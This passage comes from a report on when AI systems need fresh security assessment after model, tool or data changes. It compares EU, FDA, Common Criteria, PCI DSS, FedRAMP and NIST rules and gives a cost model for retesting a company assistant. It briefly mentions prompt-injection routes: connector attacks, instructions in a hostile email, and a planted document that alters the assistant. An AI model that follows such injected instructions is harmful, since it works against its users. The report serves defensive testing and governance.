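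A developer that deliberately changes a model in a way that triggers an update must complete a full risk assessment before releasing the change, but it can keep the parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate. Under the Code, developers must also update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and review their overall safety framework at least every 12 months.

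A new model that resembles an assessed one may need less assessment. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), developers must use independent outside evaluators unless they have already shown that the model is comparably safe or they cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. A developer that claims a model is "similarly safe or safer" must justify the comparison in its report. The same finding can also exempt the developer from a six-monthly update.

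This shortcut is reasonable for two nearly identical models, but general similarity is weak evidence about any particular vulnerability. For example, GPT-5.5 was worse than GPT-5.4 at resisting known connector attacks. The company also cannot treat compliance with the Code as evidence that its assistant is secure, because a model can pose no greater systemic risk than its predecessor and still be more likely to follow instructions in a hostile email.

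### Changes that a regulator approves beforehand

In the United States, the maker of a medical device often needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The maker decides first whether a change meets that test. Since December 2022, US law has also allowed a predetermined change control plan, in which the FDA approves certain future changes along with the device. The FDA's guidance for AI software divides the plan into three parts:

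1. A description of the planned modifications.
2. A protocol that sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release the update, including the results that count as a pass.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the modifications and of how the protocol controls those risks.

Suppose a program detects strokes on brain scans, and its maker wants to retrain it with images from new scanners. The maker's plan might require the retrained program to find at least 95% of the strokes in a separate set of scans. If the program meets this threshold and the plan's other conditions, the maker can file the results and release it without a new submission. If it finds only 93%, the plan does not permit the release. As with a release gate, the maker sets the threshold before it knows the result.

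The FDA expects a plan to describe specific changes that the maker can test. A promise to use whichever language model a supplier releases next would probably be too vague. The EU has a similar exemption for planned changes. The FDA reviews the maker's plan, but the provider of a recruitment tool in the EU assesses its own.

Even a good plan for updating an AI system can miss effects on other systems. CERRE gives the example of a hospital in which one AI system rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that rating to set its alarm thresholds afterwards. A planned update makes the first system more accurate but changes the distribution of its ratings. The alarms may then work less well, although nobody has changed the second system and neither system has undergone a substantial modification.

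### Certificates and penetration tests

Three established security schemes use different combinations of dates and changes to determine when a new assessment is required. Common Criteria is an international standard for certifying products such as smart cards. PCI DSS is the payment card industry's security standard, and FedRAMP is the US government's programme for authorising cloud services.

| | Common Criteria | PCI DSS | FedRAMP |
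|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any change to the certified version | 12 months since the last penetration test, or a significant change | A significant change, plus a yearly assessment |
| Who judges the change | The certification body, using the developer's impact analysis | The organisation, subject to its assessor's review | The cloud provider, using FedRAMP's categories |
| What they must redo | Little testing for a minor change, a re-evaluation for a major one | The penetration test, then a retest of any repairs | Checks on the affected security controls |
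| What they may keep | Laboratory results for unaffected parts | Old results as a record, but not in place of a test that is due | The existing authorisation, in most cases |

Under Common Criteria, a minor change leads to "maintenance", which extends the certificate to the new version without a full laboratory evaluation. Maintenance does not update the evidence that the product can resist attack, and Germany's certification body states in its maintenance reports that it has not reassessed this resistance. A developer who wants current evidence can request a separate reassessment of the unchanged product against newer attacks. Because certification applies to specific versions, a buyer may have to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a repaired version without a certificate.

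PCI DSS requires penetration tests from inside and outside the network. The tester can be an employee, but must be qualified and independent of the systems under test. The standard also lists changes that an organisation must treat as possibly significant, including new software in the card-data environment, major upgrades, changes in how card data flows and changes of supplier. A new outside model provider could count as such a change if its model processes card data.

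FedRAMP used to require approval before a significant change. In 2025 it published rules that let cloud providers make most such changes without approval, as long as they notify their government customers. Providers can give notice after an "adaptive" change but must give it before a "transformative" one. FedRAMP lists adding a model to an already approved AI service as an example of an adaptive change, while an AI feature that uses government data in a new way can be transformative. The rules save time, but under them adding a model counts as a modest change, even though replacing a model can invalidate much of what an injection test established.

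NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is voluntary and produces no certificate that could lapse. It recommends monitoring AI systems in use and deciding in advance how often to review risks. NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI also recommends red teaming for prompt injection and checking that fine-tuning has not weakened security controls. These recommendations suit the company's assistant better than most binding rules, but each organisation has to choose its own thresholds and dates.

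### Three changes to the company's assistant

Suppose the company's assistant changes in three ways in one month. Its supplier updates the model without notice, the company installs a new email tool that can send attachments, and staff add 10,000 documents from a business the company has bought.

None of the rules and standards described here would currently oblige the company to retest:

- The AI Act's high-risk requirements do not apply until December 2027, and a general office assistant may remain outside them even then.
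- The Code of Practice applies to the model's developer, if it has signed.
- The assistant is not a medical device, so the FDA has no role.
- The company has no Common Criteria certificate to maintain.
- PCI DSS matters only if the assistant can reach payment card data or affect its security.
- FedRAMP matters only if the company sells the assistant as a cloud service to US federal agencies.
- NIST's framework is voluntary.

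The company may have duties under other laws. For example, the EU's data protection law requires organisations to test their security measures regularly where the risk to personal data calls for it.

The AI Act is the hardest case, because managers use the assistant to summarise job applicants' CVs. CERRE finds it unclear whether this use makes an almost identical assistant high-risk. The company's assistant would probably be high-risk if it ranked applicants. As Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, the Commission published draft guidelines on this classification in May 2026. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that they include agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. The assistant has never had a conformity assessment, so there is no assessed version to compare it with. A change in how managers use it could therefore matter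 more in law than any of the three technical changes.

The table shows what would probably happen if each set of rules did apply.

| Rules | Silent model update | New email tool | 10,000 new documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, as a high-risk system | New assessment if the change was unplanned and affects compliance | New assessment likely, because the tool adds a function and a route for attacks | No new assessment unless compliance or purpose changes |
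| Code of Practice, for the developer | New report before release if the change is material | No effect from one customer's tool | No effect |
| FDA | New review if it could significantly affect safety and no plan includes it | Same test as for the model | No new review if an approved plan includes such updates and the tests pass |
| Common Criteria | Certificate does not extend to the new version | Probably a major change | No effect if documents are outside the certified product |
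| PCI DSS | New penetration test if the company classifies it as significant | New penetration test likely if card data can pass through the tool | New test only if card data moves or the protected area changes |
| FedRAMP | Notice to agencies likely | Notice likely, in advance if the change is transformative | Probably routine |
| Yearly test | Found up to 12 months late | Found up to 12 months late | Found up to 12 months late, if testers include the documents |

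Rules that require a new assessment after a change work only if someone knows about the change. If the supplier updates the model without telling the company, the company won't know that a new assessment is due. The amended AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information the provider needs to comply. The company could ask for a similar contract now that requires advance notice of model changes.

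Changes to the documents would trigger the fewest reviews, because most of these rules treat documents as content rather than as part of the product. But a single planted document can change what the assistant does. Zhou notes that if regulated software behaves differently enough after a document update, it may need reassessment or a notice to the regulator.

### Fixed dates, change triggers and cost

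A test on a fixed date happens even if nobody reports or classifies a change. It can also reveal that attackers have improved while the system stayed the same. But a yearly test quickly goes out of date, because the company expects seven changes in six months, so each configuration lasts about 26 days on average.

Requiring a new assessment after a significant change prompts reassessment sooner than a fixed schedule does, but it gives people an incentive to call a change minor, to combine several changes into one, or to postpone a repair. Small changes that each fall below the threshold for a new assessment can also add up to a large one without triggering one, unless assessors compare each version with the last one they assessed in full.

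The company can roughly compare the costs. Let *K* be the cost of a full test, *T* the time between tests in years, *h* the number of harmful changes a year, and *L* the expected loss if a flaw stays in place for a year. A flaw that appears at a random time waits half an interval on average, so the yearly cost is

K/T + hLT/2

and it is lowest when T = √(2K/(hL)).

A full test of 1,700 attempts costs about $17,000 at $10 an attempt, the midpoint of Bhardwaj's estimate. Suppose there is one harmful change a year. If the company instead tests after each known change, as in its six-month plan, it makes 10,600 attempts a year for about $106,000. The plan includes a full test with each model upgrade, about every three months, which would also find unannounced changes. Suppose a quarter of harmful changes are unannounced. The table adds the expected losses to the cost of the tests:

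| Loss if a flaw remains for a year | One test a year | Best fixed interval | Tests after each known change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $67,000 | $58,000 (every 7 months) | $109,000 |
| $400,000 | $217,000 | $117,000 (every 3.5 months) | $119,000 |
| $2 million | $1,017,000 | $261,000 (every 7 weeks) | $169,000 |

The loss figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that a full test finds every flaw and that tests after known changes stop flaws before release. Under those assumptions, testing on fixed dates is cheaper when a flaw does little damage, and testing after changes is cheaper when a flaw could be very expensive, so no single schedule suits every system. For an assistant that can access the payroll, the company has good reason to use both.

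Formal assessments are less frequent partly because they cost more. If using an outside laboratory made each full test 16 times as expensive, the best interval would be four times as long, or 14 months instead of 3.5 in the middle row. An organisation can still run its own cheaper tests between formal assessments, particularly after changes that the rules classify as minor.
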